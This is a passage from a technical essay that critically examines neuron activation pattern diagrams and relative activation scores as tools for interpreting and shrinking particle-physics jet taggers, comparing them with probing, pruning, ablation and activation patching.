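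Language models have the same problem. The logit lens gave sensible results on GPT-2, where the intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, but it worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some words until the very end of the network. The paper's remedy is the tuned lens, a learned linear map (plus a constant) for each layer that translates the activations before they reach the model's output layer. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a single learned map of this kind raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

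A tuned lens and a probe measure slightly different things. Researchers train the tuned lens to match the model's final output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this can hide intermediate steps of the computation. Rai and Ganguly trained their probes on the true labels, so their result means that the class can be read after the first layer, but not that the model has already computed its answer by then. They also note that linear probes give only a lower bound on the information in a layer, because the probes miss information encoded non-linearly.

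The result doesn't transfer directly to the networks in the NAP diagrams. A transformer's running vectors have no preferred set of axes, so roughly speaking, one can rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the network computes. A layer of ReLU nodes doesn't allow this in general, because ReLU acts on each node separately. Individual nodes therefore mean somewhat more in TopoDNN than individual coordinates do in a Particle Transformer. In both kinds of network, though, failing to find information with one method doesn't show that the information is absent. Training a probe on each layer of TopoDNN, MB8S and F would take little compute and would show the first layer at which a linear classifier can tell the jets apart.

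### Separation that the output doesn't use

When the map shows a different top node for each class, the layer contains some information about the class. If node P is the most active for class A and node Q for class B, at least one of them must have a different average on the two classes, since otherwise the same node would come first both times. The map doesn't show how much information the layer contains, because the activations of individual jets can overlap heavily even when the averages differ.

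It also doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Take a last hidden layer with three nodes and the output y = 0u + 0v + w − 2, where a positive y means class A:

| | u | v | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on class A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation on class B | 0 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| RNA score on class A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | |
| RNA score on class B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | |

In the diagram, nodes u and v separate the classes perfectly, but both have an outgoing weight of zero, so deleting them would not change the network's output. The output depends entirely on w, which is dim for both classes.

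Training might of course make such cases rare, so it is worth asking how much real networks depend on nodes that respond differently to different classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ₂ its average on the remaining classes. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. Rescaling a unit doesn't change it. For the two-node layer in which the classes differ in size, it gives both nodes 9/11, or about 0.82, where the difference map gives zero. It still gives zero when the classes differ only in combination.

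Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises, to test how lowering or raising selectivity affects accuracy. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR10 images, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2%. In ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in every model and dataset they tried. They also checked whether the networks had merely moved selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units, and found that it had fallen in those sums too.

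These experiments count against both readings of the map. A network can classify well when its units have almost the same average activity on every class, and stronger differences between classes don't imply better classification. The experiments don't test NAP diagrams directly, since each unit is a feature map averaged over an image and the networks sort many more than two classes. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs of training impaired learning. Selective units may therefore help a network to learn even if the finished network could do without them.

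Information that a probe reads easily at one layer may have no effect on the output there. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a transformer represents its partner's expertise. A probe read this best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output, and interventions only began to work near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them did change the prediction, even though probes could recover little about the count. Rai and Ganguly probed their jet tagger and also ran ablation and patching experiments, the kind of test needed to connect a readable signal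 to the decision.

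## Quiet nodes and smaller networks

Activity sparsity is the fraction of a network's hidden nodes with an RNA score below a threshold. Khot and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2, which they say they chose arbitrarily. About 70% of the hidden nodes in TopoDNN fall below it and count as quiet. They took this and the early class separation as a sign that a simpler network would be enough. They trained smaller versions of TopoDNN, MB8S and PFN, and most of these performed about as well as the originals.

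The success of the smaller networks doesn't show that the quiet nodes were idle, even though it looks like a prediction that came true. These are new networks with new weights, not the original networks with the quiet nodes removed. Their success also doesn't show whether a particular quiet node can be removed, and the RNA score shows this in only one case.

### Counting quiet nodes

TopoDNN's activity sparsity is 0.86 on background jets, 0.76 on top jets and 0.70 overall. The overall figure is the lowest because a node must score below 0.2 on both classes to count towards it. Of the 420 hidden nodes, 296 meet this condition and the other 124 reach 0.2 on at least one class.

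The overall figure is the better guide for deleting nodes, because a node that is quiet on only one class can still influence the decision.

TopoDNN's overall sparsity of 0.705 mostly reflects its first layer, which contains 300 of the 420 nodes. The other three layers have 120 nodes between them, and at least one node in each must score 1. If the remaining 117 were all quiet, 179 of the first layer's nodes (60%) would be quiet too. If none of them were, the first layer would have 296 quiet nodes (99%). Both extremes are compatible with the overall sparsity, so almost nothing about the later layers can be inferred from it. It also counts every node equally, although deleting a node from the first layer removes 193 parameters and deleting one from the last removes 14.

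The threshold causes another problem because it is relative to the most active node. Suppose a layer has 100 nodes, each with an average activation of 1. All of them score 1.0, and the sparsity is zero. If one node's average rises to 6, the scores of the other 99 drop to 0.17 and the sparsity jumps to 0.99, even though their activations haven't changed. Plotting sparsity against a range of thresholds would at least show whether a result depends on the choice of 0.2.

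### When deletion is safe

ReLU activations are never negative, so a node's score is exactly zero only if every activation in the sum is zero. The node then outputs zero on every input in the evaluation set, and deleting it leaves the network's outputs on that set unchanged. For a two-class tagger, this requires a score of zero on both classes.

The result extends to new jets only statistically. If a node is inactive on all 400,000 jets in the top-quark test set, with 95% confidence fewer than about 8 in a million similar jets would activate it. (For an event that never occurs in N independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is approximately 3/N.) Jets from a different momentum range could still activate it.

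The PFN has quiet nodes in Φ, whose latent values are zero for every jet. Each latent value is a sum of non-negative activations over particles, so a zero sum means the corresponding node is inactive on every particle. Deleting one such node removes 201 parameters: 100 incoming weights, a bias and 100 outgoing weights. The network doesn't need retraining, and its output on those jets is exactly the same.

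A low but non-zero score guarantees nothing by itself. To see what else one needs, let ρ be the node's RNA score and A the average activation of the most active node in its layer. The node's own average activation is then ρA. Deleting the node changes the total of node k in the next layer by the node's activation times |vₖ|, where vₖ is the weight between them. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the average change in node k's activation is at most

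ρA|vₖ|

The same argument applies at each later layer. One multiplies the absolute weights along every route from the deleted node to the output and adds up the products. If C is this sum, then

average change in the output ≤ ρAC

Here the output is the value before the final sigmoid or softmax. A node in the last hidden layer has only one route to the output, so C is |v| and the bound is exact.

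A diagram shows ρ but not A or C. In a last hidden layer with A = 10, a node with a score of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 3 moves the output by 3 on average, while a node with a score of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.05 moves it by 0.45. Deleting the quiet node therefore changes the output nearly seven times as much on average. Rescaling a node can change its score but not the product ρAC.

The bound applies to the average change, so individual jets can change by much more, but it limits how many do. If the average change is 0.01, at most 1% of jets can change by 1 or more.

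Deleting many nodes at once is riskier because their bounds add up. If 179 quiet nodes in TopoDNN's first layer each scored 0.1, their combined activity would be nearly 18 times that of the most active node, so they could easily matter as a group even if no single node did.

### Bright nodes that can go

A constant node can have the highest score in its layer and still be unnecessary. If it always outputs 5 and has a weight v to some node in the next layer, it adds 5v to that node's total. Adding 5v to that node's bias has the same effect, so the constant node can be deleted. In the balanced version of the three-node network, adding h₃'s contribution of 25 to the output bias of −25 gives a bias of zero, and the network computes the same function without h₃.

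This also works approximately for a node that varies a little. Suppose a node outputs 8 on half the jets and 8.2 on the other half, with an outgoing weight of 1. Deleting it shifts the next node's total by 8.1 on average. Folding its average into the bias first reduces the average error to 0.1. The remaining error depends on how far the activation strays from its mean, which the RNA score doesn't measure.

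### How the smaller networks performed

Khot and colleagues report the results below for the three top taggers. The Interaction Network results come from Roy and Neubauer, and Duarte and colleagues report the same figures. The background rejection figures are again for taggers that keep 30% of the top jets.

| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | AUC | Background rejection | Activity sparsity |
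|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN | 300, 102, 12, 6 | 59,000 | 0.971 | 278 | 0.705 |
| | 240, 80, 10 | 42,000 | 0.972 | 309 | 0.818 |
| | 120, 40, 6 | 16,000 | 0.972 | 305 | 0.584 |
| MB8S | 200, 200, 50, 50 | 57,000 | 0.980 | 796 | 0.426 |
| | 200, 200, 50 | 55,000 | 0.980 | 816 | 0.416 |
| | 200, 200 | 45,000 | 0.980 | 775 | 0.452 |
| PFN | Φ: 100, 100, 256; F: 100, 100, 100 | 82,000 | 0.980 | 699 | Φ 0.811; F 0.530 |
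| | Φ: 100, 100, 64; F: 64, 100, 100 | 38,000 | 0.978 | 653 | Φ 0.617; F 0.439 |
| | Φ: 100, 64, 32; F: 64, 100, 100 | 28,000 | 0.978 | 603 | Φ 0.576; F 0.436 |
| Interaction Network | 60, 60, 20 (twice); 60, 60, 24 | 25,554 | 0.9902 | – | 0.56 |
| | 32, 32, 16 (three times) | 8,498 | 0.9887 | – | 0.52 |
| | 32, 32, 8 (three times) | 7,178 | 0.9884 | – | 0.48 |
| | 16, 16, 8 (three times) | 2,842 | 0.9862 | – | 0.40 |

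Roy and Neubauer write that the Interaction Network can be much simpler without compromising its performance. That is hard to accept for the smallest version, given how little the original network's results vary between training runs. Duarte and colleagues trained the original network ten times, and its AUC averaged 98.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The smallest network's AUC of 98.62% is 18 standard deviations below that average, and the two intermediate networks are 5.5 and 7 standard deviations below it. Small networks may vary more from run to run than large ones, but they would have to vary far more to explain these gaps.

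Shrinking the network raises the share of signal–background pairs in the wrong order from 1.02% to 1.38%, or by about a third, but cuts the number of parameters by a factor of nine. That could be a very good trade for a trigger. Duarte and colleagues also say that their list of smaller networks isn't exhaustive and that they didn't rigorously optimise them, so a better one of the same size may exist.

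They also report a fidelity score, which is 1 minus the average absolute difference between two networks' predictions. The smallest network's fidelity to the original is 96.12%, so its predicted probabilities differ from the original's by 0.039 on average. To judge whether that difference is small, one would need the fidelity between two separately trained copies of the original, which would also disagree on some jets.

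*The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019), a benchmark study that trained nine copies of each tagger on the same dataset, is the best available guide to the spread for the top taggers.

| Background rejection | Benchmark | Original in the NAP study | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN | 295 ± 5 | 278 | 305 |
| MB8S | 867 ± 15 | 796 | 775 |
| PFN | 891 ± 18 | 699 | 603 |

The smaller TopoDNN networks are at least as good as the original, and the difference for MB8S is small enough to be due to chance. PFN's background rejection, however, falls by 96, about five times the benchmark's uncertainty, and the smallest version accepts about 16% more background. Khot and colleagues describe the smaller PFN networks' performance as comparable, which is fair for the AUC but generous for background rejection.

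All three original networks are also weaker than their benchmark counterparts, PFN by 22%. Part of that gap may come from the inputs, since the benchmark rotated and reflected each jet before giving it to PFN, while Khot and colleagues only centred it. Even so, a smaller network that matches one of these originals may not match a stronger one.

NAP diagrams show average activations, which don't measure how uncertain a prediction is. Bose, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) nevertheless write in *Interplay of Traditional Methods and Machine Learning Algorithms for Tagging Boosted Objects*, a review of jet tagging, that the diagrams "help in estimating the uncertainties in event classification". This mistake probably also stems from repeated training. The top-tagger study's point was only that small networks take less computation to retrain many times, and the uncertainty estimate comes from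 comparing the retrained copies. Bose and colleagues also credit RNA scores and NAP diagrams with different uses, although the diagram only plots the scores.

### What retraining tests

Training a smaller network tests how many nodes the task requires, not which nodes the original network used. Suppose a network has two hidden nodes that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is the average of the two. Both nodes score 1.0, so the activity sparsity is zero and the diagram shows no quiet nodes. The network relies on both nodes, since deleting either one halves the output. But the task requires only one, because a new network with a single node can compute the same function.

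Redundancy of this kind offers another explanation for the smaller versions of PFN, which come closest to following the diagram layer by layer. Khot and colleagues saw that the latent layer was sparse and that almost 40% of the nodes in F's first layer had scores very close to zero for both classes. They cut the latent layer from 256 nodes to 64 or 32, and F's first layer from 100 to 64. The latent layer was a good choice because about 63% of the original's parameters belong to connections into or out of it. But the latent values are so highly correlated that a few dozen principal components capture nearly all the variance in the most important ones. A latent layer of 32 nodes might therefore work nearly as well even if none of the original 256 had been quiet.

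The other top taggers are weaker tests of the diagram. MB8S lost its last one or two layers because the classes separate early, but its two widest layers kept all 400 nodes, so the experiment doesn't address quiet nodes. TopoDNN lost one layer and some width. Its first two layers have 40% and 39% of their original width in the smallest version and 80% and 78% in the middle version, sizes that someone might well have tried without seeing a NAP diagram.

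None of the published NAP studies includes a control, meaning a network shrunk to the same size without looking at the diagram. Researchers could make one by scaling every layer by the same factor, choosing the widths at random or running an ordinary architecture search. If those networks performed just as well, the diagram would have added nothing to the choice of size.

*19 Parameters Is All You Need* (2023) describes a tagger called nPELICAN. With as few as two channels in its hidden layer, it achieves a higher AUC than TopoDNN. A version with 101 parameters comes within about 1% of the AUC of ParticleNet, which has 498,000. These results suggest that TopoDNN's 59,000 parameters were never a good measure of the task's difficulty, so it is not very surprising that 16,000 are enough. The comparison is not a control for the diagram, though, because nPELICAN has a different architecture.

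In the Interaction Network experiments, all three smaller versions also lost 12 of the 30 features for each track and 5 of the 14 for each secondary vertex. At the original widths, however, dropping those inputs would only reduce the parameters from 25,554 to 22,374. The network that Duarte and colleagues retrained without these inputs, apparently with its hidden layers unchanged, still reached 99.00%. Most of the reduction in parameters and most of the drop in performance therefore come from the narrower layers.

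### Quiet nodes after retraining

If quiet nodes were simply surplus, smaller networks should have fewer of them. The Interaction Network fits this expectation, as its sparsity falls from 0.56 to 0.40. (Duarte and colleagues describe the 8,498-parameter version as sparser than the original, but their table gives 0.52 against 0.56.) TopoDNN doesn't fit it. Converting its sparsity figures into numbers of nodes gives the following:

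| TopoDNN version | Hidden nodes | Below 0.2 on both classes | At least 0.2 on either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 420 | 296 | 124 |
| Without the most energetic particle's momentum | 420 | 358 | 62 |
| 240, 80, 10 | 330 | 270 | 60 |
| 120, 40, 6 | 166 | 97 | 69 |

Removing a single input halved the number of active nodes, while the AUC fell by only 0.001. Removing 90 nodes also halved the number of active nodes, and removing another 164 raised it slightly. This number seems unlikely to measure what the task requires, since it varies by a factor of two between networks that perform almost equally well. Some of the variation may be due to chance differences between training runs, which would be just as much of a problem for anyone choosing a layer size from one diagram.

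The Particle Flow Interaction Network supports the same conclusion. Its second half has layers of 64, 100 and 100 nodes, as in the smaller PFN networks. In the version with the higher background rejection (1,041), that half has a sparsity of 0.712, against 0.439 and 0.436 in the smaller PFNs. The best tagger in the study therefore has the quietest second half, although its first half, Φ, is much busier, with a sparsity of only 0.208. Sparsity alone is weak grounds for shrinking the second half again, because the same reasoning would apply to nearly every network in the study, including those that had already lost performance.

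The Interaction Network shows this most clearly. The original has 424 hidden nodes, about 237 quiet and 187 active. The first smaller version has 240 nodes, comfortably more than 187, but its AUC is already well below the original's. Even in the smallest version, 40% of the nodes are quiet, so a designer who kept removing nodes until the sparsity was low would have removed too many.

### Pruning a trained network

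Pruning methods remove parts of an existing network, which the NAP studies didn't do. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) used activity to choose which nodes to remove. They measured how often each node output zero, removed the nodes with an unusually high share of zeros, continued training from the remaining weights, and then repeated the procedure. They usually set the cut-off at one standard deviation above the layer's average, which removes about 16% of a layer's nodes each time.

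On LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, four rounds of pruning cut the parameters by a factor of 3.85, and accuracy fell from 99.31% to 99.26%. On VGG-16, an image classifier, six rounds cut the parameters by a factor of 2.59, and accuracy rose from 68.36% to 70.44%. The rise probably came more from the extra training than from the pruning. The 68.36% baseline is for the original network without the extra training, and accuracy jumped to 71.17% after the first round, then drifted down as more nodes were removed.

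Accuracy before retraining is more informative about the quiet nodes themselves. When Hu and colleagues pruned several of VGG-16's later layers at once, they removed only a fifth of the parameters, but top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct label among the five best guesses) fell from 88.44% to 46.65%. Nodes that were mostly zero clearly mattered to the network before it was retrained. Retraining then raised accuracy to 89.58%, so the final result alone would not have revealed the damage. Hu and colleagues also warn that removing too many neurons at once causes losses that retraining can't repair. Retraining did repair the loss in this example, but after two more rounds accuracy ended at 87.60%, slightly below the original.

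They also compared pruning with training a smaller network from scratch. In LeNet's first fully connected layer, which had 500 nodes, nodes output zero 52.3% of the time on average. Pruning the layer to 349 nodes, with inherited weights, lowered the share to 42.7%, but in a 303-node layer trained from scratch it was 55.1%. So small networks trained from scratch can be as inactive as the large ones they replace, which may be what happened with TopoDNN's middle version.

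The share of zeros is 1 minus the firing frequency, so it doesn't depend on a node's scale, but it also leaves out the outgoing weight. Take three nodes in a last hidden layer and four jets:

| Activations on the four jets | Outgoing weight | RNA score | Share of zeros | Average activation × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.15 | 0% | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 5 |
| 10, 9, 10, 11 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0% | 1 |

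Pruning by RNA score would remove the first node, and pruning by the share of zeros would remove the second. The third node is the brightest in the layer but has the least effect on the output.

Wanda, a pruning method for language models, uses both factors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score each weight as

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

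where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared activations over a small set of text. They then remove the lowest-scoring weights into each output node, without any retraining. This is close to the bound above, which also multiplies activity by weight, except that Wanda squares the activations and applies the score to single connections.

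Sun and colleagues compare weights only with others that feed the same output node because this worked better on language models, though they didn't see the same benefit on image classifiers. In a ReLU network, this choice also means that rescaling a node doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling the sending node leaves |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂ unchanged, and rescaling the receiving node multiplies all its incoming scores by the same factor.

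The method was tested on Meta's LLaMA models by removing half the weights in their linear layers and averaging the accuracy over seven tasks. It was compared with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

| Average accuracy (%) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.99 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude | 46.94 | 62.74 |
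| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 66.30 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 66.67 |

Adding activations to the pruning score recovers more than half of what magnitude pruning loses on the smaller model and nearly all of it on the larger one. Activity therefore helps identify what to prune, as long as the score also includes the weight.

Wanda remains a standard point of comparison. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, still describes it as much better than magnitude pruning and competitive with SparseGPT. The project combines structured pruning, which removes whole components, with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. For a trigger, removing whole nodes has the advantage of shrinking the layers, which zeroing scattered weights does not do.

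A simpler pruning method might be enough for jet taggers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as simple and effective for smaller networks, and TopoDNN is about 100,000 times smaller than LLaMA-7B. One could prune the trained TopoDNN to 166 nodes in four ways: by RNA score, by activity times outgoing weight, by weight alone and at random. Each version would then be retrained with several seeds. If pruning by RNA score did no better than random pruning, the score would be hard to defend as a guide to network size.

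## Testing whether a node causes the decision

A node matters to a tagger's decision if changing the node's activation would change the decision. Getting from a bright cell to a node that matters takes several claims, and most of them need evidence from outside the diagram:

| Claim about the node | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Its average activation is large for its layer | the NAP diagram |
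| It sends a large signal to the next layer | its outgoing weights |
| The signal differs between top jets and background jets | its average on each class, with a shared denominator |
| The difference reaches the output | the weights of all later layers |
| Without the node, the tagger would decide differently | an intervention |

The diagram shows that a node's activation is large and gives part of the evidence on how the classes differ. Even a node that sends a large, class-dependent signal to the output may be dispensable, because another node may carry the same signal. Only an intervention can show whether the decision depends on the node.

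### Two entries in a comparison table

Khot and colleagues compare masking, SHAP, LRP and the RNA score in a table. They list only the RNA score as not susceptible to spurious correlations, and they say it gives a global explanation but not a local one, but neither claim follows from the score's formula.

Khot and colleagues define a local explanation as a set of scores for individual features on one data point, and a global explanation as the same thing for the whole dataset. Under a literal reading of these definitions, the diagram gives neither, because it scores nodes rather than input features. If node scores count, the diagram can give a local explanation, because the evaluation set can contain just one input s. The score is then aⱼₖ(s) / maxₘ aₘₖ(s). In the three-node network from the earlier sections, h₁, h₂ and h₃ score 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0 on the input (2, 1), and 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 on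 (4, 1). A physicist could draw such a diagram for one misclassified jet. Khot and colleagues study only global explanations, so the entry may describe how they used the method rather than what it can do.

The paper doesn't define "spurious correlations", but the term seems to refer to a problem it discusses with MB8S, where some inputs rank highly mainly because they are correlated with other inputs. The RNA score avoids this problem because it doesn't rank inputs, but it can have the same problem with nodes. When two nodes are perfectly correlated, both keep their scores regardless of which one the next layer uses.

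A spurious correlation can also be a shortcut that works in the training data and nowhere else. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* warns that taggers may learn artefacts of the simulation, such as details of how it models the detector, and then do worse on real collisions. Suppose node m responds to a real property of jets, and node g responds to an artefact that only simulated top jets have:

| | Simulated top | Simulated background | Real top | Real background |
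|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of m | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation of g | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RNA score of m | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RNA score of g | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On simulated jets, the map shows a different top node for each class, which the NAP papers take as a good sign. This separation comes entirely from the artefact and disappears on real jets. Activations depend on the data, so a score computed from them reflects any correlations in the data.

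### Switching a node off

Ablation tests a node in a network that has finished training:

1. Run the network on a labelled test set and record the outputs.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the node's activation with a fixed value on every jet. Leave the weights alone and recompute everything after the node.
3. Compare the two sets of outputs, for example by the fall in AUC.

Zero ablation uses zero as the fixed value, while mean ablation uses the node's average over a reference set. The choice matters most for nodes that are always on. In the version of the three-node network where h₃ has an outgoing weight of 5 and an output bias of −25 cancels it, the results are:

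| Intervention | y on class A | y on class B | Correct out of 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 6 | −2, −6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| h₁ set to 0 | −2, −2 | −4, −8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| h₁ set to its mean, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, −4 | 3, and one tie | 1.0 |
| h₃ set to 0 | −23, −19 | −27, −31 | 2 | 1.0 |
| h₃ set to its mean, 5 | 2, 6 | −2, −6 | 4 | 1.0 |

Zero ablation makes the constant node h₃ look as important as h₁ when importance is measured by accuracy. Mean ablation, which has the same effect as removing the node and adding its average contribution to the next layer's biases, shows that h₃ carries no information. None of these interventions changes the AUC. Zeroing h₃ shifts every output by the same amount, which preserves the ranking, and h₂ still ranks the inputs correctly without h₁. An ablation result therefore depends on the replacement value and on how the damage is measured.

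*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation in image classifiers. A possible reason is that many ReLU units are usually off. If a node outputs 0 on nine jets and 10 on a tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Mean ablation then changes the node's output on all ten jets, while zero ablation changes it on only one. A third option is to replace the node's activation on each jet with its activation on another jet chosen at random, so that the value is one the node really produces.

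Ablating a component may also cause damage by disturbing the network, rather than by removing what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of block. For every block, they compared mean ablation with a control that adds the same disturbance with its channels shuffled. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same point, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

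In the smallest MambaVision network, the real ablations did almost the same damage as the controls, with an average difference in accuracy between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a pure transformer, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the comparison can detect a difference. The MambaVision difference is small partly because removing a single block from that network lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in the two attention-only networks.

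### Copying an activation between runs

Patching replaces a node's activation with one from a different input:

1. Run the network on a "clean" input and save the node's activation.
2. Run it on a contrasting "corrupted" input.
3. Run the corrupted input again with the saved activation in place, and recompute everything after it.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean result:

recovery = (y(patched) − y(corrupted)) / (y(clean) − y(corrupted))

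In the three-node network, let the clean input be (4, 1), with y = 6, and the corrupted input be (1, 4), with y = −6. Patching h₁ raises it from 1 to 4, so y becomes 8 − 8 = 0 and the recovery is 6/12 = 0.5. Patching h₂ also gives a recovery of 0.5. Patching h₃ gives a recovery of 0 whatever its outgoing weight, because its activation is the same in both runs.

The patched run with h₁ = 4 also has h₂ = 4, a combination that none of the four inputs produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of two nodes fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0). One input may produce the activations (r, 0) and another (0, r). Patching the first node's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at distance √2·r from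 the centre. Their general proof covers every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common intervention methods produce activations outside the natural range in practice.

A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose the three-node network has one more node downstream, k = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 6), which adds 3k to y. On all four natural inputs, h₁ + h₂ is 3 or 5, so k outputs 0. In the patched run the sum is 8 and k outputs 2, which raises y from 0 to 6. The recovery for h₁ is now 1.0, and a researcher would conclude that h₁ accounts for the whole decision, even though half of that effect runs through k, which no natural input activates.

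Researchers still dispute how often this happens in real networks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work on both sides. It also cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Grant and colleagues propose an extra training objective that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that this reduces divergence in general without targeting the harmful kind.

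### Redundant and backup nodes

Ablation and patching can give different results for the same node, and both can be correct. For example, suppose three nodes each output 1 on top jets and 0 on background jets, and y is their sum minus 0.5. Patching any one of them from a top jet into a background jet raises y from −0.5 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one on a top jet only lowers y from 2.5 to 1.5, so the decision stays the same. Each node is therefore sufficient to produce the decision, but none is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised model and shows that neither measurement limits the other.

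A node can also have a backup that becomes active only when the node is removed. Let p and p′ both output 1 on top jets and 0 on background jets, and let the next layer contain q = ReLU(p′ − p), with y = p + q − 0.5. Normally q is zero on every jet, so y depends only on p. Ablating p raises q to 1 on top jets, and the output doesn't change. Researchers have found a similar effect, called self-repair, in language models, where later components partly restore the output after an earlier one is removed.

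In a NAP diagram, q would be completely dark. Deleting q from the intact network is safe, but after p is deleted, only q separates the classes.

Ablating components one at a time can understate their combined effect. When Kousar and Zia removed all MambaVision blocks of one type at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block effects. The damage compounded far less in their shuffled controls, so disturbance alone doesn't explain this result.

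### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of whether a unit's activity pattern predicts its importance. They ablated units in a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits and in two image classifiers. They then compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, the index that Leavitt and Morcos later used in training. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 images, mostly because of the early layers. Many highly selective units did little damage when removed. This counts against inferring a unit's importance from a difference in its activity between classes, but it doesn't test the RNA score directly, since selectivity and relative activity are different quantities.

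*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely lowers overall accuracy, but found that it often greatly lowers accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicts this loss reasonably well. For instance, removing a unit that responds to beds made the network much worse at recognizing bedrooms and similar scenes.

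Leavitt and Morcos suggest that reliance on single-unit ablation may explain why studies of selectivity disagree. Ablation can show whether a trained network uses a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to learn one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes the same criticism of ablation evidence. This is less of a limitation for a NAP diagram, because the claim that a bright node matters is about the trained network.

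### Six attention heads in a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly ran both kinds of intervention on the small Particle Transformer that they also probed. It has 16 attention heads, four in each of its four particle layers. Each head computes how much weight each particle gives to every other particle and outputs a vector for each particle, so switching one off removes much more than a single node, or one cell of a NAP diagram.

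Rai and Ganguly zeroed each head in turn and measured the fall in the logit difference (the log-probability of "top" minus that of "background"), averaged over 5,000 top jets. Two heads stood out, with falls of 1.49 and 1.47. Because this measure uses only top jets, a head that adds the same amount to every jet's score would also look important, just as h₃ did under zero ablation. Their next test avoids this problem by using the AUC. They kept the six most important heads and zeroed the other ten, which gave an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model.

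They describe this as 97.3% of the full model's AUC, which sounds better than it is because random guessing would score 51% on that scale. The share of signal–background pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 2.1% to 4.7%. For the lowest-mass third of jets, the AUC falls from 0.948 to 0.858.

Random sets of heads make a useful control. Across 200 random sets of six, the AUC averaged 0.869, and eight sets matched or beat the chosen circuit, placing it at the 96th percentile. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets do at least as well. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that the circuit isn't unique, and they didn't test whether it is minimal. The most important head reaches 0.868 on its own, so a stricter control would use only random sets that include it.

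Rai and Ganguly averaged the importance scores over five training runs and found the same heads on top each time. They take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and not the random starting point. This needs checking, because the runs may have shared their starting weights. The heads within a layer are interchangeable, like the nodes in a fully connected layer, so if the runs were independent, the most important head of the first layer would land in the same position all five times only about once in 256 tries.

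The other result concerns redundancy. Rai and Ganguly zeroed the circuit's heads in pairs and reported the damage from each pair next to the sum of the two separate effects. Solving those sums for the single heads gives the following for pairs within one layer (L0H1 is head 1 of layer 0, counting from zero):

| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
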